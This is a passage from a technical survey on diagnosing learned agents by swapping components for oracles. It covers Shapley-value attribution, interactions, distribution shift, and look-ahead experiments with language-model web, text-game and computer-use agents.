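|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where |S| is the number of members in S. For three parts, an oracle's gain has a weight of 1/3 when it comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which exactly one other oracle is already there.

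The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the gain among parts that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the full gain, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a part that never changes the result gets nothing. If a score is the sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Each module's share of the gain also depends on the module it replaces. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) tests all 16 combinations of four modules in language-model agents, taking each module from either the model under test or a fixed baseline model, Llama3-8b-instruct. A stronger baseline would leave a smaller total gain to divide among the modules.

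### What the average hides

Correcting the transition model gains 15 points if the rewards stay wrong and 50 if they are already right, so its share of 32.5 matches neither gain. An agent with no interaction between the two errors could have the same two shares, scoring 52.5 with only the transitions corrected and 47.5 with only the rewards corrected. For that agent, correcting only the transition model would gain the full 32.5 points.

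When errors cancel, averaging over the order of the swaps can hide them. In the first example, each oracle changes the return by −1 when it is swapped in first and by +1 when it is swapped in second, so both Shapley values are zero, as they would be if both learned parts were perfect. The full table of returns distinguishes the two cases.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a factorial experiment on language-model agents with five optional components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu added or removed components rather than substituting oracles, but interactions are calculated the same way. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, reflection had a Shapley value of only +0.004. In the first run of all 32 combinations, adding reflection lowered the score of an agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score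 of an agent with both tools and structured reasoning from 0.217 to 0.271. The near-zero average therefore seemed to combine two substantial effects of opposite sign.

When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten random seeds, the interaction fell from 0.126 to 0.045. Reflection still lowered the score of the agent with tools, from 0.233 to 0.193, but the gain in the other case shrank to 0.005. A single run per combination can therefore greatly exaggerate an interaction.

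Liu also found that a formula with one constant effect per component predicted left-out combinations better than one that also had a term for every pair (R² of 0.87 versus 0.75), and concluded that the effects are mainly additive. But tool use alone accounts for much of the variation, since combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. A formula can therefore fit well overall and still miss interactions among the other four components. The ten pairwise terms are also hard to estimate from 32 scores.

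### Unfamiliar inputs after a swap

A swap can also cause a failure by changing the inputs that reach the remaining parts. This is substitution-induced shift.

Suppose a transition model always places the player one cell too far left, and the value function is trained only on the model's predictions. The value function learns to give each predicted position the value of the cell to its right, which corrects for the offset. When a simulator supplies the true positions instead, the value function still makes this correction, which is now an error, and the agent may walk into a pit that it used to avoid.

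The new inputs can also be unlike any in the component's training data. A value function trained on blurry predicted images may output almost any number for a sharp one. Reward predictors trained on predicted states carry the same risk.

The swap can also change the agent's behaviour. With a better transition model, the agent may get further into a maze and reach rooms where the value function has no data. Those value errors are a real weakness, because any improved agent that reached the rooms would face them. By contrast, errors that arise because the value function has not trained on sharp images may disappear once it does. The experimenter can check for a shift by measuring the value function's error separately on predicted states and on the simulator's states, using long simulator rollouts as the reference.

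Other machine-learning systems made of several parts have the same problem. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a three-stage image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model writes 500 candidate captions from the list without seeing the image, and a ranker picks the best. Paid online workers served as the oracle by correcting one stage's output. The later stages then ran on the corrected version, and other workers judged the final caption.

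In one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Once workers had corrected the list, the caption got worse. The image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, which the language model treated as improbable, so it wrote about a person instead. Across 1,000 images, the results were:

| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
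| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The gains from correcting each of the three stages alone add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by correcting all three together, so there seems to be little interaction on average. But this average includes captions that a correction made worse, and interactions of opposite sign may cancel in it. The table has only five of the eight possible combinations of corrections, so we can't calculate the interaction between any two stages or the Shapley values.

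Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1 percent, while correcting only the activities lowered it by 0.7 points to 57.1 percent. Nushi and colleagues attribute the weak result for activities to the language model, which sometimes used the corrected word in a sentence that made no sense, such as "A woman holding an office". The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that correcting the activities helped on its own.

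### Impossible states in the simulator

An oracle can receive unsuitable inputs too, if the experimenter loads impossible predicted states into a simulator.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Such agents often subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when their model seems uncertain, and the researchers tested whether these penalties track the model's real errors. They first trained policies inside the learned model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from these policies' imagined rollouts into the MuJoCo physics simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

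The simulator also needed a displacement value that the model didn't predict. The researchers set it to zero and found that this did not affect the predicted dynamics. MuJoCo accepted almost every imagined state, including some that may have been physically impossible, but it could not handle extremely large numbers, so the researchers clipped the states to the range from −10 to 10.

If the simulator clips velocity to 10 and the model predicts 25, the simulator starts from 10, so the comparison no longer measures the model's error from the state it predicted. Even without clipping, the simulator's output may mean little. If the predicted state puts a robot's leg inside the floor, the simulator will still compute a next state, but there is no correct one to compute because the situation never occurs in the real task.

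In the experiment, the error averaged over many rollouts usually grew with the number of imagined steps, but within a single rollout it came in spikes, and the model often recovered afterwards. The model was sometimes wrong in states close to its training data and accurate in states far from it. Likewise, after a component swap, the remaining components will not necessarily fail when they receive unfamiliar inputs.

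Starting the simulator only from real states avoids the problem, because it never has to start from an impossible one. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) does this for an agent that teaches a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements. The agent's learned model predicts how a small change in the actions would affect the return over 64 steps. The researchers reset the simulator to 5,456 states from the agent's stored experience and made the same changes there. When the predicted effect was below the median, the simulator confirmed 95 percent of it. For predicted effects between 3 and 10 times the median, it confirmed 45 percent, and for the largest it confirmed none. However, the test does not show what the model does in states that occur only in its own predictions.

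### A learned model that beat the perfect one

A correct model can also be harder to learn from. In *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained largely identical agents on rollouts from either learned models or a perfect one. On the harder versions of one environment, PanFlute, some learned models led to better final performance than the perfect model.

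PanFlute has several pipes, and each action activates the bottom cell of one of them. The activation moves up one cell per step and disappears after reaching the top. The agent earns a reward only when the top cells of all pipes are active at once, so it must choose the actions in one particular order. With nine pipes, the chance that random actions produce this order is 1 in 9⁹, or about 1 in 387 million. The environment also occasionally jumps to a rewarding state, so the models can learn that such states are good.

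The perfect model gave no reward when only eight of the nine pipe ends were active. The learned models mistakenly gave a partial reward that grew with the number of active ends, which let the agent improve step by step toward the correct order. One of them also made success seem closer than it was by predicting that all nine ends would become active when only most of them would.

To test the explanation, Young and colleagues saved a learned model at several points in its training and trained a value function from scratch with each version. A version from the middle of training led to near-perfect play fastest. With further training, the model predicted less reward for partial success and became less useful for learning.

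Substituting an oracle during training in PanFlute would therefore show negative headroom, even though the learned model was inaccurate. The model's mistakes compensated for a weakness in the agent's exploration, and another learning algorithm might not have that weakness. Young and colleagues did not combine true transitions with learned rewards, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from the partial rewards alone.

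In Seaquest, Holland and colleagues' Dyna-style agent sometimes did better with a learned model than with the perfect model, which they had used to measure "best case planning performance". Young and colleagues suggest that smoothing could also explain this result, but nobody tested that explanation in Seaquest.

Smooth predictions can also help agents that differentiate through their model, as the exploding gradients in value expansion suggested. *PWM* (2024) trained policies inside a learned model on five simulated control tasks, and these policies earned higher rewards than those from SHAC, which uses the true dynamics and rewards. The paper attributes this to the learned model being smoother than the true dynamics, which change abruptly. The two methods have similar but not identical designs, so the comparison is less controlled than the one in PanFlute.

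### Finding the time steps responsible

The swaps described so far replace a part throughout an episode. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the dynamics at individual time steps. The method takes a policy that did well in a world model (a simulator or learned model of the environment) but worse in the real environment, and searches for the steps at which the difference between the two environments caused the drop in performance.

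The method records one run in the real environment and replays it many times. In each replay, some steps use the world model's transition and reward, and the others use the real ones. As long as the replay is in the same state as the recording and takes the same action, the real steps reuse the recorded outcome, which keeps chance events the same. Once the replay departs from the recording, the method draws new outcomes. Each time step then receives a Shapley value for its effect on the return, as each component did in the earlier examples.

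Testing all combinations is impossible, because a run of 1,750 steps has 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them. The method therefore narrows the search:

1. It divides the run into two halves and treats each half as a single part.
2. It estimates the Shapley value of each half by replaying the run with different combinations.
3. It discards any half whose value per step is close to zero.
4. It divides what remains in two again, and repeats until the blocks are single steps.

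For 1,750 steps this takes 11 rounds. In each round, the method tests every combination of the remaining blocks if the replay budget allows it. A budget of 100 replays per round allows at most six blocks, which have 64 combinations.

In the main example, a trained agent played the video game Pong. It won with the maximum score of 21 in the ordinary game, which served as the world model, but its score fell to 15 in the "real" version, where the screen went black for single steps. The main text counts 15 blackouts (an appendix lists ten for what appears to be the same run). Only two blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the drop in score. The first did not affect the score until about step 600, so examining the moment the agent lost the point would not have revealed the cause. Comparing images would not have revealed it either, because all the blackouts looked alike.

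Two other tests used modified versions of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. In one version, collecting the coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, but the images stayed the same. In the other, wind pushed the agent left during 70 percent of its jumps. The table compares the number of replays the method needed with the number needed by a version that estimates all time steps at once. Each test had ten runs with different random choices of replays.

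| Test | Run length | With narrowing | All steps at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100 | 28 | 750 |
| Pong | 300 | 34 | 4,200 |
| Pong | 3,000 | 156 | Failed with 5,000 |
| CoinRun, harmful coin | 1,000 | 136 | Failed with 5,000 |
| CoinRun, wind | 1,000 | 76 | Succeeded in 2 of 10 runs |

Success meant the agent regained its full return once the researchers removed the disturbances at the top-ranked steps. In the longest CoinRun test with wind, this required removing only two of about ten shortened jumps.

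The third environment was a small MiniGrid room in which a scripted agent walked in circles before going to the goal. The researchers subtracted 0.1 points at one, two or five randomly chosen steps, and the method found all of them in runs of up to a million steps. A run 10,000 times as long needed less than five times as many replays. Apart from its length, this was an easy case, because the penalties never changed the agent's actions and so could not interact.

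The method's speed depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few steps have any effect. With 20 responsible steps, testing every combination would take about a million replays per round. The proof that the method finds the right steps also assumes that grouping steps into blocks creates only small interactions, and that all the responsible steps change the return in the same direction.

The last assumption excludes cancelling errors. If one blackout lowers the agent's return by 3 points and another in the same half raises it by 3, replacing the whole half doesn't change the return. The method may then discard that half and miss both. Li and colleagues suggest a second search that uses the absolute change in return, but this is also zero when the two effects cancel exactly. Starting with smaller blocks would help if the two steps fell in different blocks.

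The comparison of success rates in Pong also slightly favours the method. The researchers used the method's own ranking to find the smallest number of steps whose removal restored the full return, then had the competing methods remove the same number. The result for the two blackouts still holds, since removing them did restore the score.

All the experiments used an unmodified simulator as the world model, rather than a learned one, and an altered simulator as the real environment, so states could be transferred freely between the two. With an agent like MuZero, the experimenter would first have to convert between internal states and game states.

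The method measures how much better a fixed policy would have done if reality had matched the model at certain steps. Unlike an ordinary oracle substitution, it does not measure how well the agent would do with a more accurate model. In the CoinRun test, for example, the method identifies the harmful coin as the cause of the loss, but an agent trained with the correct reward might have avoided the coin. Because each replacement changes both the transition and the reward, the method also can't show which was wrong. Once it has reduced a run to two steps, though, a full factorial experiment on both parts at both steps would need only 16 combinations.

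### Controls that help

One control is to swap in both orders: the experimenter adds each oracle on its own to the fully learned agent, then starts with all the oracles and puts back each learned part on its own. In the second example, true transitions are worth 15 points by the first method and 50 by the second, which reveals the interaction. For k parts, this takes 2k + 2 combinations. With two or three parts, that is no fewer than testing every combination, but with five it is 12 instead of 32. The smaller design can miss interactions that appear only in the combinations it leaves out.

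Another control is to retrain the remaining parts after the swap. In the example with cancelling errors, a reward predictor trained on true transitions learns that x is worth 1, and the return rises from 0 back to 1. The mismatch between the parts therefore caused the earlier drop. As with retraining on shifted data, the original agent needs the same amount of extra training for a fair comparison.

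Retraining doesn't always remove the mismatch. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a system for self-driving cars in which one network estimates depth from two camera images and others use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. They reduced the depth network's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the detectors. The table gives the average precision of one type of detector, where higher is better:

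| Depth estimates | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| Improved network | 38.8 | 27.6 |
| True depth | 68.1 | 55.2 |

The improved network was more accurate for objects within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test included only people within 20 metres, so better depth estimates should have helped, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved network raised the pedestrian score from 30.5 to 34.2. A second type of detector also got slightly worse at finding cars, but its pedestrian score hardly changed.

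Retraining can also fail because the new part removes information. Suppose a final classifier combines two models that make different mistakes. If an improved version of one makes exactly the same predictions as the other, the second model no longer adds any information, and retraining the classifier cannot recover what was lost.

The depth results also show why it is useful to mix oracle and learned outputs gradually, since true depth helped enormously but a small step towards it did harm. In a model-based agent, the experimenter can use the oracle's prediction with probability p at each imagined step and the learned prediction otherwise, then measure the return at several values of p between 0 and 1. Averaging the two predicted states is riskier, because if one has the player in the left corridor and the other in the right, the average may put the player inside the wall between them.

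If the return falls at first and recovers only when p is close to 1, the other parts probably depend on the old part's errors. The experimenter can then raise p slowly while continuing to train those parts, so that their training data includes some of the oracle's states before they have to rely on them. Nushi and colleagues also suggest using partial corrections, but because developers can rarely build a perfect component. If most of the headroom appears between p = 0.9 and p = 1, a moderately better transition model may gain very little.

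## Language-model agents that simulate their own actions

A language model can also act as a transition model. Given a web page and a proposed click, it predicts in words what the click would do. An agent can then compare several clicks before making one, much as MuZero compares moves. Researchers test such agents with the same kinds of swap as in earlier sections, but the parts are harder to separate because one network often performs all their functions.

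### One network in three roles

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced, operates websites from screenshots. Suppose a user wants a hard disk from an online shop. Before every real action, the agent goes through four steps:

1. **Propose.** The language model suggests several actions, such as clicking "Electronics", clicking "Office Products" or typing "Disk" into the search box. It then drops those that look irrelevant.
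2. **Simulate.** For each remaining action, the model describes how the page would change. To look further ahead, it imagines another action on the predicted page.
3. **Score.** The model judges whether each imagined outcome completes the task (1 point), is on track (0.5) or is neither (0). The agent averages several of these judgments.
4. **Choose.** The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the new page and starts again.

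| Role | Corresponding part | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Policy or policy prior | A candidate list that includes a correct action |
| Simulator | Transition model | The real environment |
| Scorer | Value function, and reward predictor for finished tasks | A true success test, or the true value of each outcome |

In WebDreamer's main version, GPT-4o proposes actions, simulates their results and scores them, with a different prompt for each role. Replacing the simulator therefore leaves the same weights in the proposer and the scorer. If the model wrongly predicts that hard disks are listed under office products, it may propose that click, simulate a page full of disks and score the page highly. Substituting the true page corrects only the simulated page, and the proposer may still leave out the right click.

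WebDreamer's scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be wrong and that unreasonable ones probably mean failure. If an experimenter replaces the predictions with real outcomes but keeps this prompt, the scorer may score a real page too low because it is surprising.

### Running the candidates for real

In an oracle-environment ablation, the experimenter runs each proposed action in a copy of the real environment and gives the scorer the true outcome instead of the simulator's prediction. The proposer and scorer stay the same, so the change in success rate is how much the agent would gain from a perfect simulator.

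The experimenter must be able to return to the same starting point after testing each candidate action. In a text game, replaying the earlier commands is enough, and on a desktop computer researchers can save and restore a virtual machine. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used private copies of websites. They reset the site and repeated all the earlier actions because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. None of these methods works on a live shopping site if a candidate action places an order.

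A true outcome can also contain information that even a good simulator could not predict, such as the search results on a page the agent has never opened or the contents of a closed drawer. It also includes error messages, although a good simulator could often predict those. Some oracles also reveal whether the agent succeeded. The one in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) returns the true observation, the true reward and whether the episode has ended, so it also replaces part of the scorer.

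Hiding new content from the scorer is one way to limit these leaks. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, instead uses a tool that tries out plans in a forecast copy of that city. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents it has already seen. But the tool also recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day, so it replaces the scorer as well as the simulator.

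### Imagined pages and real ones

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with Koh and colleagues' tree search, which explores a real copy of the site. The search takes an action, scores the page it reaches, and continues from the most promising page found so far. Of 233 tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark, an agent without look-ahead succeeded on 17.6 percent, WebDreamer on 23.6 percent (23.2 in another of the paper's tables), and tree search on 26.2 percent.

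Imagined outcomes therefore brought most of the improvement that real ones did. But tree search can look several steps ahead and backtrack, while WebDreamer looked only one step ahead, so the gap of six or seven tasks combines the effects of true outcomes and deeper search. WebDreamer used 2 to 3 times as much computing time per task as the agent without look-ahead, and tree search used 9 to 12 times as much.

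When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and scored the candidate actions alone, most of WebDreamer's gain disappeared. This ablation removes the extra text about each candidate along with the prediction, so it does not show that the prediction produced the gain.

In another experiment, they changed only the network that simulates actions. On 100 tasks on real websites, the success rate was 31 percent with the small model Qwen2-VL-7B, 35 percent after training it on 3.1 million web interactions, and 37 percent with GPT-4o. A separate test measured how often simulations led the scorer to rate the correct action at least as high as every alternative. The result was 80.9 percent of states for both Qwen2-VL-7B without the extra training and GPT-4o. Their task success rates differed by six points, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

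### Oracle scorers and proposers

Koh and colleagues' agent already searches with true transitions, so replacing its scorer measures the scorer's headroom without any simulation errors. They tried several scorers on 200 tasks:

| Scorer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 judgments per page | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
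| True success test | 43.5% |

Replacing the best learned scorer with the true test raised the success rate by 6.5 points, less than the 8.5 points gained by averaging 20 judgments instead of using one. A true value function might add more, because the test returns only 1 or 0 and so can identify a finished task but cannot guide the search towards one. Even with the true test, the agent failed on 56.5 percent of tasks, because it either never proposed the right actions or did not search far enough.

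With a budget of five pages per search, the agent solved 32 percent of tasks. Running five complete attempts and picking the best uses about as much compute, but this method levelled off at 30 percent even with seven attempts.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the scorer's accuracy directly. Their agents wrote SQL database queries or short Python programs for school maths problems. An artificial scorer compared each program's result with the correct answer, then inverted its score a fixed share of the time. Tree search did worse than picking the best of five complete programs when the scorer was right at most 80 percent of the time, and did better only once the scorer's accuracy reached about 90 percent. These errors were random, whereas a real scorer may make the same mistake about every similar program.

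The researchers then gave real scorers the results of running each program, which is close to an oracle-environment ablation for coding. Programs that crashed scored zero automatically, and the scorer saw the output of the others. The table gives results for CodeLlama-13B. Scoring accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct program scored higher than the wrong one, and task success is measured on picking the best of five programs.

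| Task | Scoring accuracy: without → with real results | Task success: without → with real results | Task success with perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (SQL) | 58.2 → 83.6% | 57.5 → 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Bird (SQL) | 49.4 → 79.6% | 13.3 → 21.0% | 27.0% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 62.2 → 70.6% | 39.7 → 42.8% | 64.1% |

Giving the scorer true outcomes closed more than half of the gap to the perfect scorer in SQL but only about an eighth in maths. Most of the improvement in SQL scoring came from catching programs that crash. A wrong maths program usually runs without crashing and prints a plausible number, so its output does little to reveal the mistake. With the same improved scorer, tree search did not beat the simpler method on Spider. On Bird it gained less than 2 points and took about 16 times as long.

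*Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) uses an oracle proposer, which places the correct action among a smartphone agent's candidates, and measures how often the agent selects it with and without predicted screens. Any mistake is then a selection error, so the test does not measure how often the agent would have proposed the correct action itself.

### Predicting correctly and acting well

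Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, measured prediction accuracy without an agent. For 2,954 transitions from 31 text games, GPT-4 read the full state of the game, often with its rules, and predicted the state after one action. When the state changed, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9 percent of the time. It did better on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on (77.1 percent), than on changes that then happened on their own, such as a cup filling with water (49.7 percent). Wang and colleagues point out that at 59.9 percent accuracy per step, GPT-4 would get ten steps in a row right less than 1 percent of the time.

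Trained simulators have since become much more accurate. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a model that kept training alongside the agent predicted 84 to 86 percent of observations word for word in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The accuracy of a frozen copy of the starting model fell from 81 to 68 percent. Each model predicted the results of its own agent's actions, so the frozen model's accuracy probably fell because its agent reached situations that the model had not been trained on.

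Better predictions don't necessarily produce a better agent. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained language models to predict the next observation, but trained some of them on observations that did not match the action. Across three settings, the mismatched data lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percent but changed first-attempt task success by only 0.51 to 2.75 percent. Much of the benefit of this training therefore did not depend on learning correct predictions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) adds that an agent may make a different decision after reading the predicted text than after reading the real text, even when the wording closely matches.

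### Changing only the note on each action

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of extra text. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At each of 1,590 decisions, the agent had four candidate actions: one recommended by an exact planner, two others that were possible, and one that could not work. The language model rated each action from 1 to 9 after reading a short note about it. Only the notes changed between conditions.

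In one decision, the agent stood at a garbage can that contained a CD it needed. Without notes, it rated taking the CD 7.34 and rated going to the garbage can, where it already was, 6.82. A note from its own simulation, which described arriving and finding the CD, raised the rating of the useless move to 7.47 and made it the top choice. A note with the true outcome, "Nothing happens", lowered the rating to 5.04.

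The table shows how often each model chose the best action:

| Note on each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| True outcome, new contents hidden | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Full true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True outcome with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

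Reversed outcomes made the models' choices much worse, so the models did not ignore the notes. Full true outcomes helped by 8 to 11 points, while the models' own simulations had no clear effect. When Chen and Chen hid the newly visible objects, the two larger models lost about two thirds of the gain from true outcomes, and Llama lost only about a third. The lost gain may have come from leaked information, although an agent could have remembered some of the objects from an earlier visit.

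Even with the full true outcomes, Llama chose the wrong action 21 percent of the time. The best action was always on the list and its immediate outcome was correct, so the scorer caused these mistakes.

The only feature of a simulation that predicted a correct choice was its accuracy about whether the action succeeded. Llama described 86 percent of failed actions as if they had worked. The larger models identified failures more often, but mostly for actions they had already ranked last without simulation. Because the same network simulated and scored the actions, the simulations mostly gave the scorer information it already had. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when Qwen wrote its simulations.

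Over whole episodes, the results looked quite different. Qwen proposed its own actions in 134 unseen games:

| Note on each candidate | Games completed |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| What the agent last saw at the destination | 87.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 90.3% |
| True outcome | 88.8% |

The agent's results with the true outcomes and with the simulations differ by only two games. Two thirds of the target objects described in the simulations were not there, so the similar success rates do not show that the simulations were accurate. Chen and Chen attribute the gain mainly to reminders. A simulation restates what the model believes about each place, and the agent revisited places less often when it had these notes. A note that only repeated earlier observations gave two thirds of the benefit.

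The scorer made one call per candidate in every condition, but the models' own simulations also required generating a note for each candidate. At single decisions, neutral notes of the same length changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so the added text alone does not explain the results there.

### Real screenshots for computer-use agents

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran the oracle-environment ablation on 360 desktop tasks. At every step, a language model proposed three actions, and the same model, prompted separately as a judge, picked one. For the oracle version, the researchers saved the virtual machine's state, ran each candidate action, took screenshots and restored the machine. These screenshots rarely differed from what later happened, and the differences were mostly in details such as advertisements. The comparison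 version used text predictions instead of screenshots.

Some agents also received a tutorial for the task. These are the success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with limits of 15 and 50 real actions:

| What the judge sees | No tutorial: 15 / 50 actions | Tutorial: 15 / 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 43.8 / 47.4% | 51.7 / 57.4% |
| Predicted text, one step | 44.2 / 48.2% | 47.8 / 54.0% |
| Predicted text, two steps | 44.9 / 49.4% | 50.1 / 51.5% |
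| Real screenshots, one step | 44.7 / 46.8% | 49.4 / 57.5% |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 48.0 / 50.6% | 51.6 / 57.7% |

Two steps of true look-ahead added 3 to 4 points without a tutorial and essentially nothing with one. The same held for a smaller and a newer Qwen model, and on 169 tasks in scientific software, where the small gains were not statistically significant.

With a tutorial, real screenshots gave better results than predicted text, so the simulator has positive headroom. But removing the predictions worked about as well as replacing them with real screenshots. This resembles the MBPO result, where a perfect model undid the harm caused by the learned one but didn't consistently beat an agent with no model. The swap also replaced text with images, so part of its effect may come from the change in format. Converting the real screenshots into text descriptions would separate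 the effect of accuracy from that of format.

All versions had the same limit on real actions, but the version with look-ahead used more compute because it needed extra model calls and extra runs of the virtual machine. It still gained nothing with a tutorial, so the difference in compute does not weaken the negative result.

Nguyen and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to classify 2,116 failures of agents given real screenshots. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was finished. The second most common was the judge's failure to recognize progress, which often led it to repeat an action that had already failed. They conclude that the judge limits performance more than simulation accuracy does.

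Every failure in this sample happened with true previews, so inaccurate predictions could hardly have been among the causes. Classifying these failures identifies the problems that remain after the swap, and the success rates measure how much the swap helped. To test the judge, the researchers could keep the real screenshots and let a true success test decide when the task is finished. They could also check whether any of the three proposed actions was useful. The study covered only Qwen models that had no training in judging previews, and stronger or specially trained judges may make better use of the previews.

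### A simulator that the agent can decline to use

In the experiments so far, the planner ran the simulator for every candidate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent decide at each turn whether to act or to try an action in an exact copy of the environment. They tested nine models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, navigating a home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. In a third condition, they told the agent to simulate before every action.

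| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulator | Episodes with any use when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Access to perfect predictions slightly improved the success of the two GPT-5 models and lowered or did not change that of the other seven. Some agents mostly ignored the simulator. Others used it but repeated the same simulations, kept revising their plans or misread the results. GPT-4o assigned these causes by comparing attempts with and without the simulator, and its main label matched a human's in 82 percent of 60 cases. Agents succeeded less often in episodes where they ran more simulations, but they may have run more because those episodes were harder.

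Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents use predictions, but the turn limit may explain part of the loss. Their algorithm counts each simulated action as a turn and ends every episode after 15 turns. When simulation was required, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 steps per episode, about 9.7 of them simulated. If the step count includes simulations, as the algorithm implies, the agent averaged fewer than four real actions, compared with about seven when it had no simulator. With so few real actions, an agent could fail even if it understood every prediction.

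The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. On the frozen lake, where GPT-5 needed few simulations, its success rate rose from 77 percent without the simulator to 89 percent with optional use and 91 percent with required use. In home navigation, it averaged almost seven simulations per episode when simulation was required, and its success rate fell from 74 to 58 percent. A fairer test would count real and simulated actions separately, so that simulations do not reduce the number of real actions the agent can take.
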